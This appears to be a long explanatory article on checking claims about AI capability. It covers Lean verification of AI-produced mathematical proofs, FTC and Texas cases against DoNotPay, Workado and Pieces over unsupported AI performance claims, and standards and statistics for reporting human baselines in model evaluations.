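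The time needed to check a theorem's statement varies enormously. One theorem in the October release excludes certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved. According to Leech and colleagues, its statement in Lean takes nine lines and relies on a definition from the standard library, which human experts check carefully. A system from the company Axiom also recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that result depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

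For around 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did. Xena had no reason to expect any code in the release to fail its tests.

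Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat, mentions three other problems a submitted proof can have. The code may not compile, it may change the theorem's statement, or it may assume extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. In the worst case, someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step.

Readers can check a short Lean proof quickly, but a very long one may need more memory than their computers have. A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian received a 12-page AI-written PDF and refused to read it until the sender had translated it into Lean. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines, and in under five minutes on a laptop he confirmed that it stated the right result and that the proof compiled. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to compile it, but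 his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't vouch for its work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean also lets people check a result without having the model. OpenAI hasn't released the model behind the October papers, which some researchers object to, so nobody outside the company can measure how often it succeeds, but anyone with the code can check the proofs. People had the weights for Reflection 70B and could rerun the tests, but a score applies only to a particular model and setup. When they couldn't reproduce a score, people could still argue about whether they had tested the right version. Even reproducing a score wouldn't rule out leakage, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them again.

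### Novelty, credit and failed attempts

Lean checks the logic of a proof, not whether someone has already solved the problem. A formal proof of Problem 333 would have been equally valid in 1977 and in December 2025. Finding an earlier solution requires a literature search, and even a careful search can miss a paper.

Lean also can't show how much of the work people did, because a proof is equally valid whether or not people helped the model. For Problem 728, Barreto and Price chose the problem and wrote the prompts. They had learned to present a problem to GPT-5.2 as easier than it was, because it made little progress when they told it the answer was unknown. Barreto then used another AI tool, Aristotle, to confirm the logic, and a software engineer had ChatGPT write up the result. Price often asked one copy of a chatbot to check another's work and repeated this until he had something that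 looked workable.

According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also said that the result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure. The company published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much people contributed to the others.

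A correct proof can still cause a dispute about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct in August 2026 over an earlier set of proofs. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper. One critic, Francesco Fournier-Facio, wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as other researchers, which a proof checker can't test for.

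The failures are just as hard for readers to see. They know that the model attempted about 4,000 problems because OpenAI disclosed it. If the company had published only the successes, the proofs would have been just as sound, but readers could not have calculated a success rate.

A proof also doesn't come with a human baseline. When AI solves a problem that had been open for decades, it does something no person had managed, but perhaps few people had tried. After AI found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that the experts who had gathered to study it would have found one themselves if they had spent the same time looking, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to search for a counterexample. We know the conjecture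 dates from 1946, but nobody recorded how many hours people had spent trying to disprove it.

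## What the law requires before a company claims its AI matches people

A company that advertises a product in the United States must have evidence for a claim before making it. Lawyers call this duty substantiation, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

### The rule

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explains why this requires advertisers to have evidence for objective claims about their products. An advertiser who makes such a claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. Making the claim without a reasonable basis is therefore deceptive, so the FTC can act without proving that the claim is false.

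The agency set out this test in a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the case, the agency warned that an unsupported claim would be illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

If evidence gathered after an ad has run proves its claim true, the FTC often decides not to file a complaint, or it may impose a narrower order. But later evidence doesn't undo the violation, and the company can't replace an inadequate study with an entirely new one.

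The evidence a company needs depends first on what its ad tells people. A company that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least those tests or studies. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, gives the example of "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever", which needs a reliable survey of doctors. By the same reasoning, an ad claiming that an AI system "beat 90% of doctors in tests" would need tests that included doctors. An ad can also imply such evidence without mentioning it, and the company is responsible for any reasonable reading of its words.

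If the ad doesn't suggest a particular level of evidence, the FTC considers six factors. The right-hand column shows how they apply to an invented app that supposedly drafts legal letters as well as a lawyer.

| Factor | How it might apply to the app |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Customers can't easily judge for themselves whether a letter is as good as a lawyer's |
| Product | People use legal letters to protect their money and rights |
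| Consequences of a false claim | A customer could miss a deadline or lose a case |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | People who can't afford a lawyer would learn of a cheaper option |
| Cost of developing the evidence | Paying lawyers to grade a few hundred letters costs far less than a clinical trial |
| What experts in the field consider reasonable | Lawyers might expect graders who don't know who wrote each letter |

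The policy statement has no formula for weighing these factors. High costs and large benefits are reasons to accept less evidence, since a very strict standard could keep companies from telling people about useful products.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold Americans a subscription for help with consumer and legal problems. It advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone at the press of a button. The FTC set out its allegations against the company in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, which it announced in September 2024 and formally issued in January 2025.

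The company's ads promised "ironclad" demand letters, which ask the other side to pay before a lawsuit begins, and warned customers against relying on "iffy" templates. Its website also displayed a quote, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, describing what the robot lawyer could do as "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. The quote came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people publish their own work.

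The service asked for very little information. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault entered a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot answered every user's questions or concerns with the same irrelevant reply about updating their personal details. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly.

According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired attorneys to do so. The service used OpenAI's ChatGPT, among other software, and none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of American law.

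The complaint doesn't include a comparison with lawyers either. That would have required giving the same disputes to DoNotPay and to lawyers and having experts grade the results. The FTC didn't need to do this, because DoNotPay had made the claim and was responsible for having evidence for it. The agency did allege that two other claims were false. One was that the service could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The other was that the basic membership included several features that were not available.

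DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, bars it from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise, conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The same condition applies to claims that the service performs like any other professional, so DoNotPay can't advertise a "robot accountant" without such evidence.

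The company also had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It must keep the evidence it relied on for a claim, and any evidence that contradicts the claim, for five years after the claim last appears. The order lasts 20 years.

DoNotPay doesn't have to test its product if it doesn't claim that its AI matches people. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to require audits before and after release. The FTC declined in its replies to public comments (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025) because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

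### Workado's 98% accurate AI detector

Workado's claim was based on a real measurement. The company sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, Workado hadn't built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had created it for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their test results.

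The 98.3% accuracy that Workado advertised came from tests on academic text. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also reported results for that kind of text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

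The FTC then made a smaller mistake in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeated it. The 53% is the share of AI texts that the tool caught, but accuracy also counts the human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If both of the students' figures come from one test with 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, their 74.5% accuracy means 149 correct answers. About 53 of those are AI texts and the other 96 are human texts, so the tool wrongly flags only about four of the human texts.

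A coin toss would flag 50 of the 100 human writers, so the FTC's comparison to a coin toss is fair for AI-written texts but not for the tool as a whole. The difference matters to a student worried about a false accusation, though 74.5% is still far below the advertised figure.

Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, requires evidence that is sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" every time the company repeats a claim about its detector. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reads this as requiring Workado to repeat its tests each time. The wording doesn't require that, but an old test could become inadequate as new models appear.

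The order also requires the company to keep specific records, including those of any steps it took to prevent overlap between training and test data (a common form of leakage) and of its reasons for thinking the test data match what customers will submit. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but the order doesn't require a payment. Two advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent testing, and the FTC again declined.

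### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

State governments can bring similar cases under their own laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the software patient data in real time.

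If severe errors are independent and occur at a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 100,000, testers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they checked only 1,000 and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 300 in 100,000.

Even a true rate of one in 100,000 could affect many patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, that would mean up to 54 severe errors.

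The Attorney General's Office concluded that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate", but it didn't announce a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company accused the state of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. The rate therefore depends partly on which errors someone counts as severe.

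Pieces reached an agreement with the Texas Attorney General's office in September 2024. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces paid no penalty, but for five years it must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and possible harmful uses.

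### Enforcement in 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency first did so on 22 December 2025, when it withdrew a 2024 order against the writing service Rytr.

That case was about Rytr's software for writing customer reviews, not exaggerated performance. The original complaint treated the feature as help for people who wanted to post fake reviews, and the resulting order banned Rytr from offering it. The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had never described a violation. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review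 that a customer would then edit.

The FTC still expects companies to have evidence for their AI claims. In the document withdrawing the Rytr order, it promised to keep holding companies accountable if they deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it cited the DoNotPay order as an example. Both commissioners who withdrew the Rytr order were also in office when the agency finalised the Workado order four months earlier.

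In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which together agreed to pay $930,000 (FTC, 2026). The agency had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they promoted as AI-powered. Like the Workado case, this one concerned what a product could do, not how it compared with people.

The agency has also proposed applying the ban on deception to AI systems' answers. In a draft policy statement, it warns that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the proposal. In its article *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object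 that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection applies much less to checking whether a company has evidence for a number it advertises, because the company chose to make the claim.

### A similar rule in Britain

The United Kingdom's code for non-broadcast advertising similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence, before an ad appears, for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could prove. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, applies the code. It can tell a company to withdraw an ad but can't impose fines. It publishes its rulings, which usually describe the advertiser's evidence and explain why it was or wasn't good enough.

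Customers in the United States may never see the evidence, because the FTC's rule requires a company to have it but not to publish it, and the agency normally requests it in private. The Texas agreement with Pieces is more useful to an outsider because the company must explain its measurements in its advertising or have an auditor support them.

### What the rule leaves out

The substantiation requirement applies to commercial claims. Someone who writes on a forum that AI beats 90% of lawyers, or that it fails at most legal work, has no legal duty to hold evidence because they aren't advertising a product, though they may still have the burden of proof in an ordinary discussion. Most research papers fall outside the requirement for the same reason. The FTC acted against Workado, which used the 98.3% figure to sell subscriptions, but took no action against the Norwegian students who published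 it.

A company's blog post about its own research on an experimental system may also promote its products, and none of these cases settles when such a post counts as advertising. The rule also applies to commercial claims that belittle AI. A law firm that advertised "chatbots get 90% of contracts wrong" to attract clients would need evidence for the number.

The FTC requires evidence only for "objective assertions", so vague praise is exempt. The complaint also quotes Workado calling its detector "one of the most trusted", but the charge is only about the 98% figure. A company that hasn't tested its product is therefore safer calling it "amazing" than giving a number, even though the number would be easier to check.

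A slogan can count as an objective claim in context. "Robot lawyer" might be harmless exaggeration by itself, but DoNotPay also promised letters tailored to each customer's case and the most relevant state law on defamation. The FTC argued that together, the ads implied the service applied the law to each customer's situation as a lawyer would.

Enforcement is also slow. Workado's website carried the accuracy claims until June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. Because DoNotPay, Workado and Pieces all settled, no court decided how much evidence their claims needed. A company that wants to advertise its AI as equal to a lawyer or doctor knows it needs good evidence, but it can't learn from these cases how many professionals to test or how closely the AI has to match them.

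## How evaluation papers should report baselines

The American advertising cases leave open how many professionals a company should test and what it should publish about them. Researchers have proposed more detailed rules for papers that compare models with people.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline. They condensed their recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure reliably how people and models differ, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

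Romero and colleagues list the faults that such reviews have found: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and scores without any measure of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues wrote a position paper, which is meant to persuade, but they also published their data for others to check. A claim that a model outperforms people can still be right despite these faults. For example, GPT-3 beat people at next-word prediction by so much that a better sample would hardly have changed the result.

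### The checklist, stage by stage

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for the reports that companies publish with new models, makes many of the same recommendations. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it often cites Wei and colleagues for its reasons. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. The points are for disclosure only, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it tells readers enough to notice the problem.

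A human baseline depends heavily on who is tested, as the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam percentile showed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to give the number of people tested, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. For experts, the report must name their field and relevant education or experience, because "expert" is vague. It must also disclose likely sources of bias, for example that all the experts came from one research group.

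Researchers should ideally choose the number of people in a human baseline using a power calculation, which estimates how large a sample they need to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, they may pay for a study that is too small to answer their question.

People and models should also answer the same questions. Researchers often shorten a test for people to save money, or ask them only about their own specialty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and people and the model both get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The model scores 70% on the whole test, while the people score 82% on a sample of 40 easy and 10 hard questions. The people appear to be 12 points better only because their test was easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore requires a report to disclose any important difference between the two tests.

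People taking the test need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. A report must at least give the time limit and the resources participants could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the researchers motivated participants and how long a typical question took. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the baseline is artificially low. In Microsoft's first study, for example, the doctors' baseline was artificially low because they could not look anything up. In a test of dangerous knowledge, an artificially low baseline makes the model seem more dangerous than it is.

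The standard illustrates this with an invented panel of 15 biologists with doctorates. They have eight hours and internet access but no AI, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for a high score. Fourteen rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. The sample report also discloses that 13 of the 15 work in the United States and that one had technical trouble and got an extra hour.

If people grade the answers, the paper must report whether they knew which answers came from a model. Ideally, it should also report how many people graded each answer and how often they agreed. If a model grades the answers, the paper must name it and report whether anyone checked its grades against those of experts or another model. Automated graders have favoured answers from their own model family, which would distort a comparison with people.

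Evaluators should report the same kind of statistics for people as for the model, including a measure of uncertainty. They should also disclose whether they decided what a score would mean before or after they saw it, because a company that picks a threshold afterwards can choose the one that makes the result look best. In one of the standard's invented examples, the company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills.

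All of this has to be in the model report itself. The report gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, because a reader who has to look for the score elsewhere may end up with a number from a news article.

### When nobody tested any people

A report without a human baseline has to explain why. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, most valid reasons will probably be that the test would be too expensive, illegal or dangerous, or that its result would be uninformative. It would be uninformative if the tasks are trivial for people or if weaker models have already far outscored experts. For full credit, the report needs supporting details, such as a rough cost estimate.

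A paper without a human baseline must give readers another way to interpret the score. In the standard's example, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45 to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. Those thresholds are judgements about risk, so quoting 65% later as the score that experts get would be a mistake. The developer of a weaker model can instead compare it with a stronger one. The standard warns that this can become a ratchet, in which each model looks acceptable next to the last while all of them become more dangerous.

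If Humanity's Last Exam had stated plainly that it did not test experts, and why, later writers would have been less likely to attribute a 90% expert score to it.

Companies did not follow these rules consistently at first. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three. The paper suggests that companies could improve considerably by copying one another's best reporting practices.

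Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found the same gaps on a much larger scale in *Evaluation Cards*, which proposes a common format for reporting evaluations of all kinds. They built a tool to collect published results and applied it to more than 100,000 of them, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Some of the missing settings may be in the original papers but absent from the databases they used.

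Their format also shows what a score measures and who reported it. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Two scores labelled "MATH" may come from different questions, and the full description lets readers see that before they compare the scores. The same description would help with human scores, which often cover only part of a benchmark.

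### Who counts as "humans"

The proposals agree that a paper should describe its reference group but differ on which group to choose. For dangerous knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* generally prefers experts in the field, because many people treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They aim to map a system's strengths and weaknesses across ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and to give the share of people it outperforms on each. They require some schooling because real-world tasks depend on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood.

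Romero and colleagues go further and use the whole population of the world. They place each question on a scale according to how many people could answer it. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed and *B* is the base of the scale, the question's level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*).

With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The researchers estimate a separate base for each ability, so that the same share of people reach a given level in, say, reasoning and knowledge. On the adjusted scales, current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in other abilities.

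Suppose 60% of virologists, 6% of adults with a secondary education and 1% of the world's population can answer a certain laboratory question. A model that answers it correctly has done something that most virologists can do but 99% of people can't.

The world population is the hardest of these groups to measure. Romero and colleagues start with results from school assessments and other tests, then give a language model a description of the people tested and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. The estimate has to account for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school. When the researchers predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's, their best method made small errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty, but the results for the whole world remain estimates.

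These disagreements are mostly about purpose. Kevin Wei, the first author of the review of 115 baselines, also worked on the world-population scales, and Anka Reuel worked on both the review and *Evaluation Cards*. A hospital deciding whether software can replace a specialist's opinion needs a comparison with specialists, and would find a score relative to all adults nearly useless. A government worried about amateurs making weapons needs to know how both amateurs and experts perform. A paper should name the comparison group every time it states the comparison, since readers tend to quote that sentence and leave out the methods section.

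### What a four-point lead can show

Suppose a model answers 82% of 200 questions correctly, and five experts average 78% on the same test. The experts' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, meaning they typically fall about that far from their average. The model leads by four points, but another set of questions or another five experts would have given a different result.

The standard error measures how much the lead would typically vary for those reasons. For the model's score it is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.7 points. For the experts' average it is 8/√5, or 3.6 points. To combine independent errors, you square them, add them and take the square root:

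√(2.7² + 3.6²) ≈ 4.5 points.

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which puts the model's lead between −5 and +13 points. The model could therefore be clearly better than such experts or somewhat worse. Readers couldn't tell this from a paper that reported only "82% against 78%".

The panel adds more uncertainty than the questions do, even though it looks like a reasonable group of specialists. One unusually strong expert among five can raise the average by several points. The table shows how larger samples would change the uncertainty if the scores and the spread stayed the same.

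| Experts | Questions | Standard error of the lead | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.5 points | −4.8 to 12.8 |
| 20 | 200 | 3.3 points | −2.4 to 10.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.8 points | −3.4 to 11.4 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.3 to 7.7 |

Neither a larger panel nor a longer test is enough by itself. With only 200 questions, the interval would still run from about −1 to +9 even with an unlimited number of experts.

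This calculation treats the five experts as a random sample of all such experts, although they may be colleagues of the researchers. It also uses the multiplier 1.96, which is too small when the spread is estimated from only five people. A standard correction for this widens the interval to about −6 to +14. Finally, the calculation includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions for the model but not for the experts, whose average would also change with a different test.

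It also assumes that the questions are independent and that the model answers each one once. Asking a model the same 200 questions five times doesn't produce 1,000 independent results. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, standard errors that take repeated answers into account can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If the 2.7 points in the example were 50% too small, the correct figure would be 5.4.

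Comparing the model and the experts question by question, which statisticians call pairing, can recover some precision. For each question, you subtract the share of experts who got it right from the model's score of 0 or 1. You then average those differences and calculate the standard error from how much they vary. The average difference is still four points, but hard questions tend to lower both scores, so part of the variation cancels out.

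Suppose the share of experts who are right has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and a correlation of 0.5 with the model's results. The choice of questions, counted for both the model and the experts, then contributes 3.2 points to the standard error without pairing and 2.4 points with it. The choice of experts still contributes 3.6 points, so pairing reduces the total only from about 4.8 to 4.3. Pairing helps far more when two models take the same test, because there is no panel of experts to add uncertainty.

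*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone who compares models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between scores. A comparison between models and people needs the same information. Readers can calculate these figures themselves if a paper publishes each person's answer to each question, but not if it publishes only the two averages.

### Rules for comparing models with models

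A paper that introduces a model or benchmark usually includes other models' scores as baselines. These are cheaper to collect than human baselines, but they can mislead in similar ways. The models should all run in the same harness, with the same reasoning effort, budget and number of attempts, and the paper should disclose any exceptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions companies that compared their own models with competitors' outdated scores.

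Copying a rival's score from its own announcement is also risky because other organisations may get a different score. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. It is safest to rerun every model in one setup.

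*AppSci-Bench*, which tests whether models can build AI agents, shows how much the setup can affect a score. It ran Claude Opus 5 in its own harness and in Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without instructions telling the model to write its own tests and keep improving the agent. With the instructions, the model scored 44.7% in the benchmark's harness and 59.1% in Claude Code. Without them, it scored 55.7% and 51.7%. A writer could therefore report that Claude Code raises the score by 14 points or lowers it by four, depending on whether the instructions were included. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the paper found that turning the instructions on or off changed no model's score by more than the usual variation between its builds.

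The budgets weren't equal either. With the same model and the instructions on, Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as the researchers' harness and didn't apply the researchers' limits. The paper discloses this and notes that the comparison isn't matched for budget. Using a common harness also has a drawback, because companies tune their models to work with their own tools. Publishing both results, as this paper does, lets readers see how a model performs on equal terms and in the setup its maker intended.

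The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task and makes three independent attempts, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once and a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times. Someone could describe this system with either "the model can do it" or "the model does it reliably". *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast about an older test of AI research skills, describes models that ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of human professionals, and considerably higher when the best of several runs was used.

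Counting the best attempt is fair if the user can tell which attempt was best. A programmer can often do this by running tests, but a patient given three different diagnoses can't tell which is right. For dangerous capabilities, the best attempt may matter most, because one set of working instructions for a weapon is enough to do harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore expects the average and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, and asks for the number of runs.

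### A recent paper read against the checklist

The human baseline in *AppSci-Bench* meets many of these requirements. The researchers excluded the people who had written the tasks, gave the two participants access to the same simulated customer as the AI, and scored human and AI work the same way. They kept the participants away from the files containing the test data. They also disclose that the participants could use Claude Code, and publish each participant's score on every task.

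The paper gives less information about the people themselves. It calls them applied scientists, but neither the section on the human baseline nor its appendix describes their experience, how the researchers recruited them or whether they had any incentive to do well. The paper gives the soft time limit of four hours but not how long anyone worked.

With only two attempts per task, the result depends on which person you choose.

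| Task | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | AI agent (average of three builds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 99% | 99% | 72% |
| Summarising customer calls | 45% | 74% | 64% |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 43% | 66% | 35% |
| Making slides | 43% | 64% | 70% |
| Airline customer service | 56% | 68% | 61% |
| Answering questions from customer data | 51% | 70% | 65% |
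| Bank customer service | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The agent loses to the stronger attempt on six of the seven tasks, but it beats the weaker attempt on four and ties on one. On average across all tasks, the weaker attempts scored 49%, the agent 54% and the stronger attempts 66%. The paper concludes that neither side is consistently ahead, which is about as strong a claim as data from two people can support.

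The paper's headline result of 59.1% isn't directly comparable with the 58% average for human attempts. The headline result takes the lowest score from three builds for each test case, which is stricter than the ordinary averages used in the human comparison. It also belongs to Claude Opus 5, while the agent in the human comparison ran on the older Opus 4.8. The two numbers therefore don't show that Opus 5 narrowly beats people, though a careless reader could conclude that they do.

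The agent's scores come from three successful builds, while the human scores include every attempt. This probably made little difference, because none of Opus 4.8's 42 builds in the researchers' harness failed during construction. Leaving out an AI's failures normally inflates its scores, so a paper on a less reliable model would need to report how many attempts it had left out.

The participants had a clearer lead in drawing out the simulated customer's unstated requirements. They drew out 83% on average, compared with 65% for the best model. The participants kept asking questions while they worked, whereas the agent usually asked all its questions before it started building.

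### Cost

The most practical objection to these rules is that hiring experts is expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which 15 experts work eight hours at $200 an hour, which would cost $24,000 before bonuses. A test precise enough to confirm the four-point lead in the example above would cost far more. If each question took 7.5 minutes, the average in the standard's example, 1,000 questions would take each expert 125 hours, and 30 experts would cost $750,000 at the same hourly rate.

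Few benchmark projects could pay that much, but they can cut the cost by giving different experts different parts of the test, if the paper explains how they divided it. A small panel is also enough when the gap is large. If the model in the example had scored 98% instead of 82%, its lead over the five experts would have been 20 points, and the interval would have stayed well above zero even after the correction for a small panel. A project that can afford only five experts can still publish their scores if it reports the interval and doesn't claim more than the data support.

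Disclosure takes little work. The standard's creators wrote sample answers and found that many criteria take only a few sentences. But Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have not widely adopted earlier checklists, partly because filling them in duplicates work. To fill in their own format, software extracts what it can from existing documents and leaves the other fields empty. That may get more papers into a common format, but software can't extract the participants' qualifications if nobody wrote them down.

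### Long tasks

Many of the tasks that AI agents now attempt would take a person days, compared with minutes for a multiple-choice question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, uses the time people need as its human baseline. A model's "time horizon" is the time skilled people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

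A task writer for METR criticised its human baseline times in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. People could give up on tasks, most had to stop after about eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. If three people would need 4, 7 and 12 hours for a task, the third runs out of time and the recorded average is 5.5 hours instead of 7.7. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the AI's time horizon looks shorter too.

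Nobody completed this contributor's own task in the allowed time, so METR estimated how long it would take, mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the estimate was higher. The contributor insists that they were honest, but the incentive would tend to make estimates too long, which would make the AI look more capable. The two problems have opposite effects, but they may not cancel out.

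A paper can deal with the cut-off by reporting the failed attempts and treating each as "longer than eight hours". Statisticians have standard methods for handling such data. The paper should also state which times are estimates and how the researchers paid the people who supplied them.

### Experts who work with AI

Unaided experts are also becoming harder to find. In August 2025, METR began an experiment on whether AI tools make software developers faster. Participants had to do some of their work without AI, and METR (2026) reported that many more developers than before declined to take part for that reason. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is too low. It also considers the results unreliable.

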